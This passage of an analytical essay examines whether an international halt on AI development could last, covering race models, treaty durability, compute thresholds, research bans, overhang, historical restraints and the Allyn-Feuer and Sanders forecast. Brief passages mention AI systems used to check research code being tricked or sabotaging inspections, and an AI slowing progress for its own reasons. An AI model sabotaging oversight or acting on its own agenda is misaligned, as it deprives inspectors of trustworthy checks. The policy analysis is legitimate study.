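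Armstrong and colleagues did not give teams the option of stopping, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose there are two teams, neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and μ is 0.5. At an enmity of 1, a team gets no benefit from its rival's success, so its expected payoff is 0.125 from racing and zero from stopping, which fits the West Point view. At an enmity of 0.5, the expected payoff is 0.375 from racing and 0.5 from stopping, so a team does better if it stops and lets its rival proceed carefully.

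The model leaves out differences in enmity between teams, learning from other teams, and the passage of time, all of which matter for a real halt. It therefore can't be used to estimate how long a follower would take after losing the leader's help.

### Could others stop too?

The West Point argument depends on the rival's behavior staying fixed, but a halt might change it. China's government may be in a hurry partly because American companies are ahead. If those companies stopped, and China could verify it, its government would have less to fear from going slowly but a better chance of building superintelligence first. Which effect is stronger depends on whether China mainly wants superintelligence for itself or mainly wants to keep the United States from having it alone. Chan's testimony is some evidence for the second motive.

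In the race model, with two teams that do not know anyone's capability and μ equal to 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But they also find that more information about capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. In the same example, with enmity at 1, the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent if both teams know each other's capabilities. Inspections meant to confirm a halt could therefore increase the danger if the halt later broke down and the race resumed.

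A unilateral halt can also help bring about a treaty, but the other side may not comply with it. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, which helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention that both countries signed in 1972. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program.

A leader could halt and plan to resume if a rival gets close, which would limit its potential losses. In the earlier example, the follower needs six months at full speed to reach the leader's present level, or 12 months at half speed. The leader could stop for that long without falling behind, and use the time to negotiate the kind of joint halt that MIRI proposes. It would need good intelligence about its rival's unreleased models, and enough chips and staff in reserve to restart quickly.

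## Could a worldwide halt last?

Suppose the United States, China and every other country able to build frontier AI have agreed to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present MIRI's draft treaty, which is meant to last for decades if necessary, but they concede that it might fail sooner. To prevent an intelligence explosion permanently, the treaty would have to meet the persistence requirement, and several of the pressures on the treaty would grow over time.

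### What would wear an agreement down?

Once everyone else has stopped, a country that secretly continues could gain a lead that nobody is trying to match. MIRI's draft agreement lets countries keep their chips to run existing models, so a government that broke it could start training quickly. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, Scher and colleagues think a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everybody would lose the AI they already use.

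A country could also leave openly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft describes a 12-month notice period, during which the other members may make sure the departing country cannot pursue superintelligence. New governments often reject their predecessors' treaties. The draft takes some of its inspection rules from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. If the United States had a 5 percent chance of leaving an AI agreement in each presidential term, the agreement would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten terms and a 28 percent chance of lasting a century.

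More countries may also become able to build advanced AI. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the United States and China could lead a halt today because they dominate both AI and world politics. If each capable country had an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of breaking the halt, the chance of it lasting fifty years would be 61 percent with two such countries and below 1 percent with twenty.

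Barnett also sorts these developments by how easily governments could reverse them. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but nobody can make a published algorithm secret again. A developer also can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model, since the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Political support for a halt can recover after a bad decade, but the knowledge needed to break the halt mostly accumulates, which tends to raise the hazard rate. A halt can be permanent only if that rate falls toward zero.

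### How quickly would a compute limit go out of date?

Suppose that a dangerous capability needs 10^26 operations today and that better methods cut this requirement sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate. After five years it would need 10^26/6^5, or about 1.3 × 10^22. MIRI's draft forbids training above 10^24 operations, so a fixed limit at that level would no longer cover it. The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would take almost 200 years to perform 10^26 operations but nine days for 1.3 × 10^22.

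The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year, and the table also includes 1.5-fold for small models.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after five years | Time until 10^24 is enough (the draft's ban) | Time until 10^22 is enough (the draft's monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 11 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
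| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^22 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^17 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The slowest rate could be the right one for a world under a compute limit, because the methods that Gundlach and colleagues found to depend on large training runs would be of little use there. Researchers might partly compensate by looking for methods that work at small scales.

Regulators could keep lowering the limit, and MIRI's draft sets up a technical body to do so. But they would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If the permitted cluster shrank sixfold a year, it would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in about 19 months. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so regulators would have to monitor those too within another year or so.

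Existing rules already have this problem. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. If better methods reduce the computation needed to train a given model sixfold each year, they would cancel out that tenfold reduction in about 15 months.

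A limit on capability would not go out of date in the same way, but capability is harder to measure. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI's chief scientist suggested, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable.

### Would a ban on research slow this down?

Limits on hardware would not stop people from finding better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could perform in 11 hours.

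These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scales. The amount of hardware used to develop new methods has also roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. A secret laboratory of that size would be easier to find than one with eight chips, which would be almost impossible to detect.

MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that making such research a crime would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce the yearly gain from sixfold to about 20 percent. The dangerous capability would then take 26 years, instead of 2.6, to come within a limit of 10^24 operations.

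But researchers often duplicate each other's work, so losing nine-tenths of them might slow progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, the 26 years would shrink to about eight. With only 1 percent of the effort left, the same progress would again take 26 years. On these assumptions, a research ban could cause a delay of decades, but methods would keep improving as long as anyone worked on them.

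Enforcing the ban would mean watching perhaps tens of thousands of researchers. Scher lists 28 measures that could help, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, and AI systems that check research code for forbidden work. Some have good precedents. American regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret government project would be much harder to catch. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but none has ever done so.

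All this assumes that people do the research. AIs that could do it would be easy to copy, and a project using them wouldn't need to hire a suspicious number of engineers. A ban would be much easier to enforce if it began before AI could automate AI research, which the AI Futures Project expects to happen in 2027.

### Would progress rebound after a halt?

If chips keep improving during a halt, developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends. This unused capacity, called an overhang, could undo some of the delay from the halt.

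Suppose that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and an explosion is five years away. A five-year halt stops work on algorithms but not the growth of compute. When it ends, developers have about 390 times as much compute and need only another 2.4 years to reach the explosion, so the halt has delayed it by 2.4 years instead of five. This accumulated compute, called an overhang, can reduce the delay to nothing, but it can't make the explosion come earlier than it would have without a halt.

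Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technical progress for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* and found no good example of a similar rebound. The closest was the land speed record. Progress nearly stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 somebody put a jet engine in a record-breaking car, and speeds rose rapidly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend. A LessWrong discussion of the study, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, adds a possible partial case in the American navy between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

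Heninger suggests several reasons why rebounds are rare. Investors and talented people leave a field that governments have banned, and some never return. The technology's inputs also improve more slowly when one of their main customers disappears, and AI is a major customer for advanced chips. Governments also seldom lift a ban completely. American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before the suspension.

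The historical record is only moderately reassuring, because few of those technologies had a worldwide ban that later ended while their main input kept improving. AI might also differ from them because, under MIRI's draft, companies would still want chips to serve their customers. But the draft would restrict research on better chips, which would limit the overhang.

Overhang also matters while the halt is in force, because a growing stock of chips increases what someone could gain by cheating and using them. If one halt lapses before governments agree on another, an overhang could let an explosion happen in a gap that would otherwise have been too short.

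### How long have other restraints lasted?

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and now has more than 180 members. Countries had limited incentive to break it, since germs are hard to control in battle and the superpowers already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union broke it anyway, with a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia's president admitted the violations in 1992. The convention survived partly because it had no inspectors to expose such a program and force a crisis.

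A single successful violation would defeat a halt meant to prevent an intelligence explosion. The Biological Weapons Convention failed by that standard almost immediately, although a treaty against biological weapons can still do a lot of good if one member cheats.

Reproductive human cloning is a better example of successful restraint. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. Dozens of countries forbid it, though the United Nations' 2005 declaration against human cloning is not binding. There is very little incentive to clone people, because cloning is dangerous for the child, most people find it repugnant, and infertile couples have better options. Professional disapproval did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui when he saw more to gain from editing the genes of human embryos. He announced the birth of gene-edited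 twins in 2018, and a court sent him to prison the following year.

Tokugawa Japan is the most famous case of a society that supposedly gave up a powerful weapon. Japanese armies used guns in large numbers in the late sixteenth century. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the writer Noel Perrin described how the country's new rulers then restricted gunmaking and warriors returned to the sword for more than two centuries.

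Historians doubt much of this story. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to hunt and to scare animals away from crops. The government kept guns too. Japan had less use for them in battle because it was largely at peace after 1638, and no foreign power threatened it seriously for most of the period. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers hurried to buy modern weapons.

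None of these restraints held for long against a strong incentive. Cloning offers little, and Japan's rulers had no serious rival until Western fleets arrived. AI offers wealth and military power to whoever resumes developing it first.

### What would make a halt permanent?

A permanent halt would need something like Bostrom's singleton, a world order with no outside rivals. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers how such a regime might arise. He argues that revolts seldom brought down totalitarian governments. Those that did not lose wars usually softened because new leaders no longer believed in the system, as happened after Stalin and Mao died. The example of richer and freer countries also weakened leaders' commitment.

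A totalitarian world government would have no foreign rivals to envy or fear, and better surveillance could help it choose loyal successors. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that one would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. That is a high probability for such a terrible outcome. But a thousand years is not permanent, and such a regime might want advanced AI for itself.

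*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes a more durable arrangement that need not be totalitarian. People die and their successors reinterpret the founders' wishes, but an institution run by human-level AI could store its goals exactly. It could keep many copies, compare them to correct errors, and consult an old version of the AI when unsure what a rule meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years.

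Nobody has tested any of this. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls his own earlier case for societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". Perfect copying keeps an institution's goals from drifting, but it does not guarantee that the goals were well chosen or that the institution can handle situations its founders didn't foresee.

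The most reliable enforcer of a halt may therefore be the kind of AI that the halt is meant to prevent. An AI able to govern the world's laboratories could probably do AI research as well. Barnett counts any model that could substantially help develop a catastrophically dangerous one as dangerous itself, so a halt on those terms would forbid that AI too. A smaller version of this problem arises with the AI systems that would check research code. Scher warns that inspectors would need to know that nobody can trick these systems and that the systems are not sabotaging the inspections.

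A halt that begins before human-level AI has to rely on human officials, whose successors may change their minds. A halt that begins between AI and AI+ could use AI as a much stronger enforcer, but somebody might steal or misuse that AI to start the explosion. If only AI++ could enforce the halt, enforcement would come too late, because the explosion would already have happened.

### Should anyone want a permanent halt?

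Most advocates of a halt want it to end eventually. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after AI safety research has had years of success and experts agree that its methods work.

A permanent halt could be a grave loss. Around 60 million people die each year, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might help to cure. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe because it would prevent most of what humanity could have achieved. People would also remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered diseases, and enforcing the halt might require permanent surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, since superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivaled power.

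The main argument for a permanent halt is that superintelligence might kill everyone, and no later generation could undo that. Luke Muehlhauser's book draft describes another argument, from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who fears that early AI systems would be badly designed and might suffer enormously.

Whether a permanent halt is better than building superintelligence depends heavily on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a good future with superintelligence is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. If the risk of catastrophe is r, building superintelligence has an expected value of 1 − r, and a permanent halt is better only if the world without superintelligence is worth more than that. The halted world would have to be worth more than 0.9 at a risk of 10 percent, but only more than 0.1 at a risk of 90 percent.

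A temporary halt is easier to justify than a permanent one. If it reduced the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, it would raise the expected value from 0.9 to 0.99, minus whatever was lost by waiting. A permanent halt therefore appeals mainly to people who think the risk will stay high however long researchers work on it, or who expect superintelligence to add little value. Everyone else would have a reason to end the halt once they believed, rightly or wrongly, that the danger had passed.

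## What do the separate probabilities add up to?

A war, a chip shortage or a law could each delay an intelligence explosion, so estimating the overall chance of a delay means combining their probabilities. The fullest published attempt is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, June 2023). They listed ten things that would have to go right for AI to transform the economy by 2043, estimated the chance of each and multiplied the estimates. Their forecast is now badly out of date, but the method and the objections to it are still useful.

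Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, which they took to be $25 an hour. That is a stricter standard than matching the effect of the industrial revolution. They also made rougher estimates for 2100.

| What has to happen | By 2043 | By 2100 |
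|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and power production grow enormously | 46% | 99% |
| *All five capability steps* | *1%* | *57%* |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
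| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Depressions do not | 95% | 98% |
| *All five derailments avoided* | *38%* | *72%* |
| **Everything together** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

The derailment figures allow for events that happen but do little harm. For war, the two put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75 percent, which gives a 30 percent chance of derailment. "AI-caused delay" means that an advanced but expensive AI warns people to stop, or slows progress for its own reasons. The second would be a motivational defeater. Leaving this row out raises the 38 percent to 42 percent.

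The combined probability is low mostly because of the capability steps. Even with no risk of derailment, it would have been only about 1 percent for 2043.

### Which capability steps has progress overtaken?

The estimate of running costs has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and used this as a rough guide to what an AI would need. They calculated that a human-level AI might cost $1 million an hour to run at 2023 prices. It would need between 100,000 and a million H100 chips, so a one-gigawatt data center could run at most six such AIs. AI companies now sell coding agents that do hours of a programmer's work on a tiny fraction of that hardware.

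The learning step is also outdated for work done on a computer, since current models learned programming and mathematics without decades of practice. The step reflected a worry that many skills take years of practice in which each attempt depends on the last. For example, an AI chef who bakes a hundred soufflés one after another needs as long as a human chef. This worry still applies to some physical work.

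For the algorithms step, the paper relied partly on the slow progress of self-driving cars, noting that Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars give more than half a million driverless rides a week. According to Waymo's own analysis, the cars are involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The robot step is still open, and the step for chips and power is partly open. The paper gave equal weight to seven possible power needs, from under 1 gigawatt to over 10,000. At the end of 2025, AI data centers worldwide could already draw about 30 gigawatts, enough in total for the three smallest cases. Treating those three needs as certain to be met would raise the estimate only from 46 to 48 percent, because the other four cases start at 100 gigawatts. Anyone who rejects the brain-based estimate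 of computing needs would also give those four less weight.

An intelligence explosion doesn't require all of these steps. AI that could do only AI research might start one without robots, and a company might pay far more than $25 an hour for it. So even in 2023, 0.4 percent was not an estimate of the chance of an explosion.

### Were the figures truly conditional?

Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps have succeeded*. The paper illustrates this mistake with Nate Silver's 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver treated the race as six stages and gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher than 50 percent.

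Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they had avoided this mistake, and that their 41 percent estimate for 2100 proved the method could produce high numbers. Readers who commented online were not convinced. One objected that the paper counted the same trouble several times, since the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War helped cause one another. Sanders replied that the worst wars, pandemics and recessions of the past century looked fairly independent to him. He added that he and Allyn-Feuer had tried to estimate the probability of each danger assuming the others did not occur.

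A century contains too few such events to show that they are independent. The estimate for depressions started from one Great Depression in about 200 years of American history, a rate that doesn't account for depressions that follow wars. But correcting it would change little, because removing depressions entirely raises the 38 percent only to 40.

The figures for war and regulation matter more, and one critic found problems with both. Much of the war estimate rests on the danger that China invades Taiwan and cuts off the supply of chips. But an earlier step assumes that chip production has grown enormously, and by then much of it might be outside Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might rely too much on where factories are today. Strict regulation would probably also slow chip production and progress on algorithms, so if those steps have succeeded,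 strict regulation is less likely to be in force.

The same critic pointed out that if the capability steps succeed by 2043, they will probably do so only shortly before then, which leaves few years for anything to go wrong afterwards. Sanders answered that the capability steps describe what would happen without any derailment, and that the other figures give the chance of avoiding one. This division is sensible and matches the structure of Chalmers's argument.

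### What if a crisis speeds AI up?

The ten steps include events that could delay AI but not similar events that could speed it up. A war, for example, might start a crash program, as the Second World War did for nuclear weapons. The critic who raised the problem of timing also proposed adding three ways AI might catch up if it was not on course for 2043: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AI, and an economic boom that pays for more research. If each has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the total probability rises from 0.4 percent to more than 14 percent. If each has a 1 percent chance, the total is still about 3 percent.

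Sanders agreed that including such events would give much higher numbers and said it was "very reasonable to do so". The correction is large because the paper assigned 99 percent probability to futures in which AI was not on course, so even a small chance of catching up adds a lot to the total. It would matter much less to someone more optimistic about AI. If the capability steps had an 80 percent chance of success, the same three events would raise the total only from 30 to 33 percent.

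### How much difference can dependence make?

Suppose the five derailment figures are separate probabilities, each estimated without regard to the others. The chances of derailment are then 30 percent for regulation, 10 for AI-caused delay, 30 for war, 10 for pandemics and 5 for depressions. If no two derailments ever occur in the same future, these chances add up to 85 percent, leaving a 15 percent chance of avoiding all five. If they overlap as much as possible, war and regulation always derail AI together, and the other three derail it only in those same futures. The chance of avoiding all five is then 70 percent.

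| How the five dangers are related | Chance of avoiding all five | Total if capability is 1% likely | Total if capability is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 15% | 0.2% | 12% |
| They are independent | 38% | 0.4% | 30% |
| They overlap as much as possible | 70% | 0.7% | 56% |

One danger could make another more or less likely. A pandemic could cause a depression, while a government at war might scrap its AI regulations to catch up with an enemy. These relationships didn't affect the paper's conclusion in 2023, because the total probability stayed below 1 percent however the dangers were related. For someone who now thinks the technology itself is likely to succeed, they could determine whether the total is above or below one half.

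The risk of derailment also depends on how soon AI arrives. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected transformative AGI within five or ten years to cut their derailment estimates substantially. If the risk is spread evenly, a 38 percent chance of avoiding derailment over twenty years means a risk of about 5 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding derailment is 78 percent over five years and 91 percent over two.

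### Why "derailed by 2043" does not mean "never"

Together the five dangers have a 62 percent chance of derailing AI by 2043. That figure includes delays that merely push AI past 2043, so it is not the chance that defeaters prevent an intelligence explosion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI came by 2043, it would most probably come in the last five years, so a delay of a few years would be enough to miss the date. If a war in 2035 moved the arrival of AI from 2041 to 2047, they would count it as a derailment.

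Their estimate of the chance of derailment falls from 62 percent by 2043 to 28 percent by 2100, even though the longer period gives wars, pandemics and depressions 57 more years in which to happen. It falls because AI research has time to recover from most of them. On that timescale, they wrote, such events matter only if they leave people durably unable to build transformative AGI or uninterested in it. The 28 percent covers long delays as well as permanent prevention, because AI that arrived in 2110 would count as derailed.

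To estimate the chance of permanent prevention, a forecaster also needs the chance that a derailment is permanent. If, for illustration, one derailment in a hundred were permanent, the 62 percent chance of derailment would imply a 0.6 percent chance of permanent prevention.

A list of pass-or-fail steps also handles cumulative delays badly. Suppose AI is on course for 2039, and a war and new regulation would each delay it by three years. Either alone would push AI to 2042, still within the deadline, but together they would push it to 2045, which is too late. A better method would estimate the arrival date without defeaters, add the length of each likely delay, and count how often the resulting date falls after the deadline. It would also show how late AI would be, which a single percentage cannot.

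### What AI forecasts leave out

Many AI forecasts set aside some or all defeaters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. They asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" and to estimate when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of this by 2047.

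The question leaves out some halts too. Respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that companies could build but chose not to use would still count. It is less clear whether a worldwide ban on AI would be a "major negative disruption", since most other science would continue.

Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, without being told to assume that science continues. Their forecast reached 50 percent only in 2116. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that the 69-year gap could conceivably reflect an expectation of major disruption to science. They also offered other explanations, such as that these respondents had first considered several specific jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder. Wording has large effects in this survey. People who named a year for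 a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away on average, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much researchers worry about defeaters.

At least one of the survey's dates is also too late. Respondents gave AI even odds of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but it took three. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

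Recent forecasts have conditions of their own:

| Forecast | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey: 50% by 2047 | No major negative disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute: median expert date of 2050 | Such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely |
| AI Futures Project: 35 to 65% before 2028 | Nobody deliberately slows development by much |

The steps of an argument can also rest on different conditions. Grace and colleagues separately asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than humans at every profession within 30 years of matching them at every task, and the median answer was 60 percent. Multiplying this by the 50 percent for 2047 gives roughly a 30 percent chance that AI reaches both milestones on that schedule. But the instruction to assume no disruption was part of the question about reaching human level, so respondents may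 or may not have allowed for a later war or ban when they answered the second question.

### Turning a conditional forecast into an unconditional one

The forecaster needs two more numbers: the chance of a disruption, and the chance that AI arrives on time anyway.

P(AI by T) = P(AI by T | no disruption) × P(no disruption) + P(AI by T | disruption) × P(disruption)

Suppose the 50 percent forecast for 2047 is right if there is no major disruption, the chance of a disruption by then is 20 percent, and AI would still have a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2047 if one occurred. The unconditional forecast is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 42 percent.

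The order of events matters too, as it does for catastrophes. A 50 percent chance over the 24 years from 2023 to 2047 is equivalent to a constant rate of about 2.9 percent a year. If disruptions that would block AI until after 2047 occur at 1 percent a year, the chance that AI comes first and on time is

(0.029/0.039) × (1 − exp(−0.039 × 24)) ≈ 45 percent.

Multiplying 50 percent by the 79 percent chance of no disruption in 24 years gives 39 percent, which is too low because it also excludes cases in which disruption comes after AI has arrived.

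Forecasters should adjust a forecast only for the defeaters it left out. An expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey who feared a permanent collapse already had a reason to put the chance of AI before 2100 below 80 percent, so subtracting that danger would count it twice. The AI Futures Project's forecast does need an allowance for a deliberate slowdown. If the middle of its range is a 50 percent chance of such AI before 2028, and a halt has a 5 percent chance of coming early enough to matter, the chance after allowing for a halt is still at least 47.5 percent.
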